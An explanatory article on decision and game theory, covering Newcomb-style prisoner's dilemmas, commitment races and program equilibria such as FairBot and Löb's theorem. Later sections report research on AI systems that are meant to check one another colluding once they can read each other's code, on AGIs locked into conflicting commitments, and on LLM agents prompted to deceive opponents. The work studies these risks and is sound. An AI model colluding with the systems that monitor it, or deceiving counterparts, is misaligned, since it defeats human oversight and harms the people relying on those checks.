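The two concepts coincide whenever the player never meets the same situation twice in one history. Conitzer's colored rooms are such a case, since Beauty never sees white twice. In an EDT equilibrium she therefore refuses the second bet, as a causal agent does, but only because the definition holds her choice in the black room fixed while she reconsiders her choice in the white one. Conitzer, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier called this restriction unreasonable for an evidential agent. It may be a sensible way to define an equilibrium, but it isn't part of EDT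 for people who know that they decide alike.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. This holds even in games with a single kind of situation and at most three moves in a row. CDT equilibria are easier to find. They are the points where, to a first approximation, no small change in the probabilities improves the plan (called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points in optimization), so a program can search for them by repeatedly adjusting the strategy in whichever direction helps most.

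Tewolde and colleagues extended the comparison in 2024. Finding either kind of equilibrium to high precision belongs to a class of problems that step-by-step improvement can solve, but possibly very slowly (CLS for CDT equilibria and PLS for EDT equilibria). At coarser precision, fast algorithms can find both, while the best plan remains hard to find. The EDT results assume a fixed number of acts per situation. Without some such limit, EDT equilibria can't be easy to find in general, because in games with one kind of situation they are the best plans. With several players, a CDT equilibrium always exists, but an EDT or Nash equilibrium (in which no player gains by changing her whole strategy) may not, and finding out whether one does is harder still.

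The 2023 paper raises the question of whether being easier to compute supports the causal concept, at least for some purposes. Ease of computation is a reason to use the concept when the best plan is too hard to compute. But the strategy worth 0 in the example above is also a CDT equilibrium, so an agent who accepts the first equilibrium she finds may do very badly.

### Choosing without a belief about location

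Wei Dai's updateless driver carries out the best plan at any exit he reaches. He needs no credence about where he is, so he doesn't have to choose between halving and thirding. An updateless Beauty in the colored rooms compares whole betting policies using Sunday's odds, accepts only the first bet, and gains 1 on average.

This doesn't determine what either of them should believe. An updateless Beauty's betting odds don't reveal her credence, because they depend on how the bookie settles up. Suppose he sells her a ticket at each awakening that pays 30 on heads. She holds one ticket after heads and two after tails, so she will pay at most 10 for each, as if her credence in heads were 1/3. If he cancels the second ticket and refunds it, she will pay up to 15, as if her credence were 1/2. Beauty can still wonder how the coin landed when no bets are on offer, and the updateless rule doesn't specify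 what credence she should have.

The dispute can also return as a question about her preferences. Suppose that at each awakening she guesses how the coin landed and gets a chocolate if she is right, but forgets the chocolate by the next day. If she considers a history with two chocolates twice as good as a history with one, she should guess tails, as a thirder would. If she cares instead about the average awakening in a history, heads and tails are equally good guesses, as they are for a halfer. An updateless agent must settle which of these she cares about before she compares policies. The driver doesn't have to, because he gets a single payoff at the end of the trip.

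## The prisoner's dilemma between players who predict each other

The absent-minded driver makes two decisions by the same reasoning and collects one payoff. Two people who reason alike also make linked decisions, but each has her own payoff.

The police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. A suspect who stays silent "cooperates" with the other suspect, and one who testifies "defects". In this game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoffs might be:

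| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other does, so it dominates cooperating. But each player gets only 1 if both defect, compared with 2 if both cooperate.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem. In his version, each prisoner may take a clear box that holds $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other does not take her $1,000. Nothing a prisoner does affects whether she gets her million. The only difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on another person's choice instead of a forecast.

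Lewis removes this difference in steps. The forecast needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. There needn't be a forecast at all, since the agent faces the same problem if the million depends on a process that *could* have been used to predict her. For example, someone could build a replica of her, give it the same choice and see what it does. The replica can be a poor one, because the evidential and causal rules disagree once the process is slightly better than chance. For a prisoner, the most readily available rough replica is another person in the same predicament.

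| Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Taking only the opaque box | Cooperating |
| Taking both boxes | Defecting |
| The extra $1,000 | The 1 a player gains by defecting |
| The $1,000,000 | The 2 she gains if the other cooperates |
| The forecast | The other player's choice |
| The predictor's accuracy | The chance that the two choices match |

If r is the chance that the other player's act matches hers, whichever she chooses, the evidential values are:

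- V(cooperate) = 2r
- V(defect) = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r

An evidential player therefore cooperates when r is above 3/4. Lewis gives a general threshold of (1 + f)/2, where f is the value of the small prize as a fraction of the large one. In the table above, f is 1/2, so the threshold is 3/4. With prizes of a thousand and a million, f is 0.001 and the threshold is the familiar 0.5005.

A causal player with credence q that the other will cooperate values cooperating at 2q and defecting at 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever q is, so she always defects, even against an exact twin. Lewis agrees with her, saying that however alike the prisoners are, neither's choice affects whether the other betrays her.

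Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie argues that if someone has an exact double in another part of the universe, she can guarantee that a stone gets thrown there by throwing one here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as useful as causation for getting things done. Lewis could grant the guarantee, but he would still deny that if she had acted differently, her double would have too. This is the old disagreement about what to suppose when considering a different act.

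A timeless player's choice depends on her credence, s, that the other player runs the same computation as she does. Suppose that if he doesn't, his choice doesn't vary with her output. By cooperating, she then gets 1 more if he runs it (2 instead of 1) and 1 less if he doesn't, so she cooperates if s is above 1/2. If players who don't share her computation match her half the time by chance, an s of 1/2 corresponds to an r of 3/4, so she agrees with the evidential player.

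Evidential and timeless decision theory disagree when the players' choices match for some reason other than a shared computation. Suppose siblings play each other, and a gene sways its carriers' choices without their noticing. Both siblings carry it in half the pairs, and neither does in the other half. Of the carriers, 95% cooperate, compared with 5% of everyone else. A player who cooperates should then expect her sibling to cooperate with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. An evidential player who knows nothing else about herself cooperates, because her expected payoff is 1.81 if she cooperates and 1.19 if she defects. A timeless player defects unless her sibling also runs her computation, because her output doesn't affect who has the gene, as in the chewing-gum case. But her answer depends on s, which nobody knows how to measure for two human beings.

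Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects Lewis's equivalence outright. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accepts that some Newcomb problems are prisoner's dilemmas and that some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems. In Sobel's sense, Newcomb's problem is a prisoner's dilemma only if the predictor, like the agent, prefers the outcome where he correctly predicts one box to the outcome where he correctly predicts two. A predictor who cares only about being right has no such preference. This is a good reason not to call every predictor a player, but it doesn't change the chooser's problem, which is all that Lewis's argument needs. Lewis concedes that if two prisoners are too unlike for r to reach the threshold, they should defect according to every theory.

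Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses the equivalence to account for both intuitions about the boxes. He argues that one should take both boxes in a single game but only one if the game repeats indefinitely, as in the corresponding prisoner's dilemmas. A causal theorist can agree, because a choice in one round of a repeated game can affect how the other side behaves in later rounds.

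### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that rational players should cooperate even if they play only once. The game is the same for both players, so if there is one rational answer, two rational players will both find it, and they will either both cooperate or both defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation, so Hofstadter concluded that cooperating is the rational answer. He called this reasoning superrationality. The philosopher Lawrence Davis had made much the same argument in 1977.

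In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument is too quick. Mutual defection also satisfies the principle that players in the same situation act alike, so the principle doesn't show that cooperating is rational. A causal theorist would add that both players can be certain of choosing alike without either choice depending on the other. If each has worked out that defecting is rational, they choose alike and each get a payoff of 1.

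The argument also seems limited to symmetric games. Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends it to other games by looking for outcomes that players would still bring about if they foresaw them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who foresaw that she would cooperate alone and get 0 could secure at least 1 by defecting, which rules out both lopsided outcomes. Mutual defection is eliminated next, because cooperating now appears to guarantee 2, and this leaves mutual cooperation. Some games have no such equilibrium. According to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), no game has more than one, and any that exists is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

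### Without the independence assumption

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only one in the prisoner's dilemma. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) finds a "two-boxer" assumption in Nash equilibrium, because the concept holds every other player's strategy fixed while one player looks for a better one.

Nash equilibrium also treats the players' choices as statistically independent, so that one player's choice is no evidence about the other's. *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (Frahm, 2016) quotes the economist Douglas Bernheim's claim that in a non-cooperative game any two agents' choices "are by definition independent events; they cannot affect each other". But choices that can't affect each other may still be correlated. Frahm thinks independence makes sense if players don't know each other's strategies, but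 not if they do.

In a later manuscript also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point out that the two criminals in the original story may have worked together for a long time, so their ways of thinking could have shaped each other before the police separated them. A causal theorist can reply that a player should treat her own choice as an intervention, cut off from whatever normally causes it, so that from her point of view it shares no cause with the other player's choice. Spohn and his coauthors answer that her choice results from her beliefs and desires, which can share a cause with the other player's.

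Robert Aumann had already allowed for correlated choices in 1974. In his correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of acts at random and tells each player only her own act, and no player gains by choosing a different one. This doesn't get the prisoners to cooperate, because a player told to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting, since she holds the other's instructions fixed.

Spohn changes what the player compares. In a dependency equilibrium, every act a that a player might choose must satisfy the following condition for each alternative a′:

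Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

Here b ranges over the other player's acts. Each side is an evidential value, so the player takes into account that the other's choice may go with hers. For the prisoner's dilemma, Spohn finds a symmetric family of these equilibria, in which each player cooperates with probability x:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
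| Defect | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

A player who cooperates expects the other to do so with probability (1 + x)/2, and one who defects expects it with probability x/2. Both acts are then worth 1 + x. If x is 1/2, the players match three times in four whichever act she considers, which is the point where Lewis's formula also has an evidential player indifferent. At the ends of the range, x = 0 is mutual defection and x = 1 is mutual cooperation. (One of the conditional probabilities is undefined at each end, so Spohn treats these as limits.)

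Dropping independence allows cooperation but doesn't require it. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, and some of the new equilibria are unattractive. In one, Ann and Bob both cooperate a third of the time, both defect a third of the time, and otherwise Ann defects while Bob cooperates. Ann averages 2 from either act and Bob averages 1 from either act, so neither sees a reason to change. Worse outcomes are possible in a game where two people get 2 each for meeting at one place, 1 each for meeting at another and nothing for missing each other. If each is sure that the other will always go to whichever place they themselves don't, they never meet, which is also a dependency equilibrium.

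Spohn and his coauthors consider adding a rule that players should choose a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, which would require them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They deny that their players believe one's choice influences an opponent's, which economists often call magical thinking. That is fair, because the players believe only that their choices have a common cause. But Spohn also says that players are free to break the dependence, and that they defect if they do. A causal theorist will say that each gains 1 by doing so, and Spohn's 2007 paper only sketches a reply.

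### Chicken with a predictor

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player wants the other to cooperate whatever she does herself. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each would like to be the one who doesn't swerve:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2 | 1 |
| Go straight | 3 | 0 |

Suppose one driver perfectly predicts the other and then does whatever is best for himself. If he foresees that she will go straight, he swerves, because 1 is better than 0. If he foresees that she will swerve, he goes straight and gets 3. She therefore gets 3 by going straight and 1 by swerving, so evidential and timeless players in her position go straight.

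What a causal player does depends on what she expects of herself. If y is her credence that she will go straight, it is also her credence that the predictor will swerve, so:

- U(go straight) = 3y
- U(swerve) = 2y + (1 − y) = 1 + y

Going straight is better if y is above 1/2. If she starts out 60% confident that she will go straight, going straight is worth 1.8 and swerving 1.6, so her confidence grows. At 40%, the values are 1.2 and 1.4, and she comes to favor swerving. Both acts are ratifiable here, unlike in Death in Damascus, where each act looked worse the surer the traveler was of choosing it. A causal player who starts out expecting to swerve can therefore end up with 1 by consistent reasoning. If she could bind herself before the forecast, she would choose to go straight.

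Being predictable can therefore be an advantage. If neither driver could foresee the other's choice, they might settle on the Nash equilibrium in which each swerves half the time. They would then crash in a quarter of their games and receive an average payoff of 1.5 each, while a predictable player who doesn't swerve gets 3.

The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. Among the 78 structurally distinct games in which two players with two acts each rank all four outcomes, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* finds six, including Chicken, in which neither player has a dominant act and one player's omniscience leads to the other's best outcome and a worse one for the omniscient player. This requires the predicted player to know that her opponent is omniscient.

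But the predictor loses because he adapts to whatever he foresees. If the other driver knew he would go straight whatever she did, she would do better to swerve and get a payoff of 1. He gains from such a policy only if she learns about it before choosing her own policy, so she now has to predict him.

### Two predictors and the race to commit

When both drivers can predict, each wants the other to adapt. The method of deleting any outcome that a player would avoid if it were foreseen leaves no outcomes in Chicken. Each player can secure at least 1 by swerving, so both would avoid a foreseen crash. Once the crash is ruled out, going straight seems to guarantee 3, but no outcome gives both players 3.

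The contest becomes what Kokotajlo calls a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He describes agents who choose purely by expected consequences as "bullies", because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. Between two such agents, the first to commit wins, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws her steering wheel out of the window. An agent comes first if the other learns of her commitment while still free to respond to it, regardless of who committed earlier.

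Suppose each driver must decide whether to commit to going straight before she knows whether the other has committed, and a driver who doesn't commit will swerve. If c is her credence that the other commits, her expected payoff is 3(1 − c) if she commits and c + 2(1 − c), or 2 − c, if she doesn't. Committing is better if c is below 1/2. If both drivers put c at 0.4, each expects 1.8 from committing and 1.6 from not committing, so both commit and crash.

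Kokotajlo worries that agents will commit before they have thought enough to see such a clash coming. In his example, two artificial general intelligences resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war over slightly different ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo isn't certain this is a big problem, and human threats are rarely so binding, but he expects agents who can alter their own code to find commitments easier to make and verify.

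No decision theory alone determines who should yield. An evidential or timeless player swerves against an exact copy, since the two then get 2 each instead of crashing. She goes straight against a predictor who will adapt to her, and swerves against someone who has already committed to going straight. To apply her theory, she has to know how the other's choice varies with hers. When two different agents model each other, they may each assume the other will adapt, and the theory doesn't determine which of them is right. For causal players, it is a stable outcome for either one to yield while the other goes straight. An updateless player relies on her prior beliefs about whom she will meet, and *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post, suggests that such players may miscoordinate more often.

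One proposed remedy is to ignore the other side until after committing, so that the other side has nothing to exploit. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) defended this approach, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days. He now claims only that his solution would keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating to disaster. Players might instead keep the right to revoke a commitment. In a game of Chicken, that could prevent a crash, but a commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* points out that a driver who can still back down loses her advantage if her opponent commits in the meantime.

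In the prisoner's dilemma, conditional commitments work better than unconditional ones. If one player promises to cooperate no matter what, the other does better by defecting. But if each commits to cooperate on condition that the other does too, mutual cooperation can become stable. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) credits this result to Kalai and colleagues. In Chicken, the players still have to agree on what to commit to. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average payoff of 2, but a driver who expects to get 3 without the toss will refuse.

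Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) try to avoid this disagreement in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that leaves everyone at least as well off, however they would have played the original. In their version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and herself 0. She would never do this on her own, because swerving is always better for her.

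The drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and bind themselves in advance to act on the result:

| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first driver writes "dare", for example, the second concedes and receives 3 of the first driver's 8. If both write it, they use a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same strategic situation as before and should write whatever they would have done. They don't need to agree on who would have yielded.

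This makes a clash less harmful without making it less likely, and it requires binding agreements. It also requires room to make one player better off without hurting the other. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, neither lopsided outcome leaves such room, so no such rescaling can improve the game unless an outsider puts in money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that contracts with an outside bettor could make an improvement possible in almost any game that isn't purely competitive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who can renegotiate after a clash, and shows that under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each secures at least the lowest payoff she could get in any efficient outcome. In the simple game of Chicken, that payoff is 1, compared with 0 from a crash.

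### Populations where only some players reason alike

Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* describes a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 99 players who follow logical decision theories, a family that includes the timeless rule, and one who follows CDT. Suppose the 99 all run the same computation, everyone plays everyone else once, and nobody can tell who is who. Each timeless player meets 98 others like herself, so she cooperates and averages 98 × 2 / 99, or about 1.98. The causal player defects and gets 3 every time. A timeless player can't get 3 by defecting, because if her computation output "defect", the other 98 would defect too and she would get 1.

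In a large population where a share s of the players are timeless and the rest defect, the timeless players average 2s if they cooperate, and the others average 1 + 2s. If s is 0.6, these averages are 1.2 and 2.2. The timeless players still do better than the 1 they would get if they all defected, but most of the benefit goes to the defectors. Once s falls below 1/2, the timeless players defect as well. If the 99 players in Arbital's tournament could recognize the causal player, they would defect only against him, averaging about 1.99 while he got 1.

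Arbital suggests that voting may be the most realistic problem of this kind, since a large electorate probably includes at least some people who reason like the voter. The number of such people matters more than their share of the electorate. Suppose voting reduces a voter's payoff by 1, and each vote for her side adds 0.001 to her expected payoff from the election. A causal voter who cares only about these payoffs stays at home. A timeless voter who shares her decision computation with 5,000 other supporters weighs the loss of 1 against an expected gain of about 5, so she votes, even if millions of other people reach their decisions differently.

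## Players who can read or simulate each other's programs

Prisoners who reason alike still have to guess how similar they are. In a *program game*, each player instead submits a computer program to play for her. Each program receives the other's source code and returns a move, and the players get the payoffs for those moves. A player's choice of program can therefore affect what the other program does.

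A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. His example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can make this comparison through quining, a standard programming trick that lets a program refer to its own source code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and trace it to work in the 1980s.

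With the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects and she gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium among programs, although mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game the programs play.

CliqueBot defects against any program that differs from it at all. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one copy has an added comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. A player could give her program a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

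Reading code also makes many equilibria other than mutual cooperation possible. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for program games, which says that equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by randomizing independently, provided each player gets at least the amount the others can't stop her from getting. In the prisoner's dilemma that amount is 1, so there is an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and averages 1, while the other cooperates half the time and averages 2.5. A player who wants both to get 2 still needs the other to submit a suitable program.

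Some ordinary commitments have a similar structure. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, which each side honors on condition that the other does, and shops' promises to match competitors' prices. Price-matching promises can make charging the monopoly price the dominant strategy for every seller, so cooperation between the players may harm everyone else.

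### Cooperation by proof

A less fragile program would respond to what the other program does, however its author wrote it. It could do this by running the other program, but if both programs ran each other, neither would finish.

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proof must start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express claims about programs because they can be encoded as claims about numbers. As long as those axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

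Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one would expect both to fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for a statement P, it can also prove P.

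This is surprising because the conditional looks harmless. Critch's example is that if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this conditional could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system therefore can't prove such conditionals for every statement. For statements about FairBot, however, the conditional can follow from the code, because finding a proof makes FairBot cooperate.

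Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Then:

1. The second program's code guarantees that if A has a proof, B is true. The first program's code guarantees that if B has a proof, A is true.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and B has a proof.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, because it follows from the two programs' code and elementary logic.
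4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.
5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence S equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P is true". Logicians can construct such self-referring sentences in arithmetic. Suppose S has a proof. Then the system can also prove that S has a proof, and from these two results it can prove P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. So if S has a proof, P is true. This statement is equivalent to S, so we have proved S, and since S has a proof, P follows.

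The argument for cooperation doesn't require the two programs to be identical. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. CupodBot cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other program defects. The same argument, with the two acts exchanged, shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when a FairBot meets a CupodBot with the same limit on proof length. In the paper's proof system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length. The two programs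 must therefore take opposite actions. No program can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

A weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against CooperateBot.

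PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for the second check. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it has to show that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. This requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic itself can't prove.

For readers who find it unkind to exploit CooperateBot, Barasz and colleagues give the example of a cold virus that "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. They don't claim that PrudentBot is the best program. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program there is another that defects only against it.

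### What limited computation changes

FairBot as described searches proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch therefore limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. If k is very small, the programs find no proof and defect. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate whenever k is large enough. The result extends to pairs of different programs, provided each cooperates if it finds a suitable proof and searches further when its opponent's code is longer.

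This shows that programs with finite resources can cooperate by proof, though it doesn't make the search practical. Duclaux and colleagues use mathematics to work out what the programs would do, because running the searches would take too long, and they checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about a program such as a large neural network.

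A limit on proof length also makes it harder to reason about failed searches. If one program cooperates only because its search found nothing, its opponent can predict this only by proving that no short enough proof exists, and that proof may itself exceed the limit. PrudentBot's second check depends on a fact of this kind. With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot can move to a stronger system, but that doesn't help when the problem is length. How long such proofs must be is an open question in logic, so Duclaux and colleagues have to leave some of their match-ups undecided.

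### Cooperation by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) avoids proofs by making simulation of the other program workable. His program cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating outright instead of running another simulation, so the chain is certain to end. Each program above then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate every time. This takes extra computing time, with an average of (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations, or nine if ε is 0.1.

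Now suppose one player submits DefectBot instead. The simulating program cooperates with probability ε and defects otherwise, so DefectBot's average payoff is:

3ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

This is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating if ε is below 1/2. With ε at 0.1, it gets only 1.2.

A less extreme deviation doesn't help either. If a player's program cooperates with probability c against the simulating program, the simulating program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. The player gains 1 whenever she defects and 2 whenever her opponent cooperates, so her average payoff is:

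(1 − c) + 2 × (ε + (1 − ε)c) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c

When ε is below 1/2, this is highest at c = 1, where it equals 2. Two simulating programs are therefore in equilibrium, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also states. Unlike FairBot, the simulating program sometimes cooperates with a defector, but it only has to run its opponent, not prove anything about it.

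The simulating program and a FairBot with a long enough search also cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to cooperate too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, and so make the simulating program cooperate, which means Löb's theorem applies as before.

The chain of simulations works like a repeated game in which each program responds to the other's previous move. Oesterheld's program plays tit for tat in this game, and other programs of the same type can follow any rule that depends only on the opponent's last move.

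Cooper and colleagues ask which outcomes this approach can sustain. With three players, the process may never finish. If each program simulates both others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one when ε is below 1/2.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this, but it may not reveal whom to punish. In Cooper and colleagues' example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 takes nothing, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, she gets 11, or 8 if player 1 takes 3 from her. She ends up worse off than under cooperation, with 5, only if player 1 takes 3 from her and player 3 also defects. But player 1 may then see player 3 defect and be unable to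 tell whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random "time step" in the imaginary repeated game. A program at the first step acts without simulating anyone. At a later step, it simulates all the players at the earlier steps, which it does by controlling the random numbers they receive. Their results depend on whether the programs can draw on a shared source of random numbers:

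- With shared randomness, simulating programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that are strictly better for each player than the worst the others can hold her to.
- Without it, these programs sustain more outcomes than Oesterheld's did, but no simulation-based program can achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes are possible is still unknown.

A folk theorem still holds without shared randomness if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The three-player game has this form, so all three can cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 also has this form, since a player gets 1 for defecting and 2 if the other cooperates.

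### Programs that see only part of each other

All these results assume that the programs can read each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the opponent might be. This distribution might reflect, for example, how the opponent behaved in some tests, or the fact that both programs come from the same company.

Partial information about an opponent's program may provably make no difference. Suppose each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but plays whichever act she likes. Her opponent can't respond to the replacement, so she can defect without losing the opponent's cooperation. If nobody randomizes over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are then the Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Players can sustain cooperation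 only if they have information about what each other's programs will actually do.

They then ran computer experiments with eight programs, including FairBot (under the name DupocBot), and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Each program that responds to its opponent has a caution level. It cooperates only if it assigns at least that probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full information.

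Full cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. With a caution level of 0.8 and information about behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 there is also a fully cooperative equilibrium. In simulations where programs with above-average payoffs become more common, every population reaches full cooperation at a transparency of 0.48 or higher. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.14, or 0.07 if the information is about the programs' code. If the programs require certainty, full cooperation is possible only at full transparency.

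The exact thresholds are fragile because they depend on the small set of programs and on how one treats the undecided match-ups. Duclaux and colleagues assume that the searches in these match-ups fail. If the searches succeed instead, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold. The result interests them because cooperation in their model stands for collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. The result suggests that designers should pay attention to how much such systems can learn about each other, though nobody has yet shown that the thresholds carry over from these toy programs to large neural networks.

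### Language models that write the programs

In the work above, people wrote the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could read and write such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they scrambled all the names in the code.

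If a program copies its forecast of the other player's move, cooperating with it gives the higher expected payoff when its forecasts are right more than 75% of the time, the same threshold as for Lewis's prisoners. The 88% accuracy in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test would exceed this threshold, but that test involved predicting how code treats an unconditional cooperator. The program would have the harder task of predicting how code treats a program that is reading it in turn.

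In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. It then saw its opponent's code and the results, rewrote its program and played again, for ten cycles in all. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards, as the agents settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat.

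Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also estimated which kinds of agent would spread in a population whose members imitate the more successful ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents could persist, and so could one of deceptive agents. In a harder game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff-maximizers took over.

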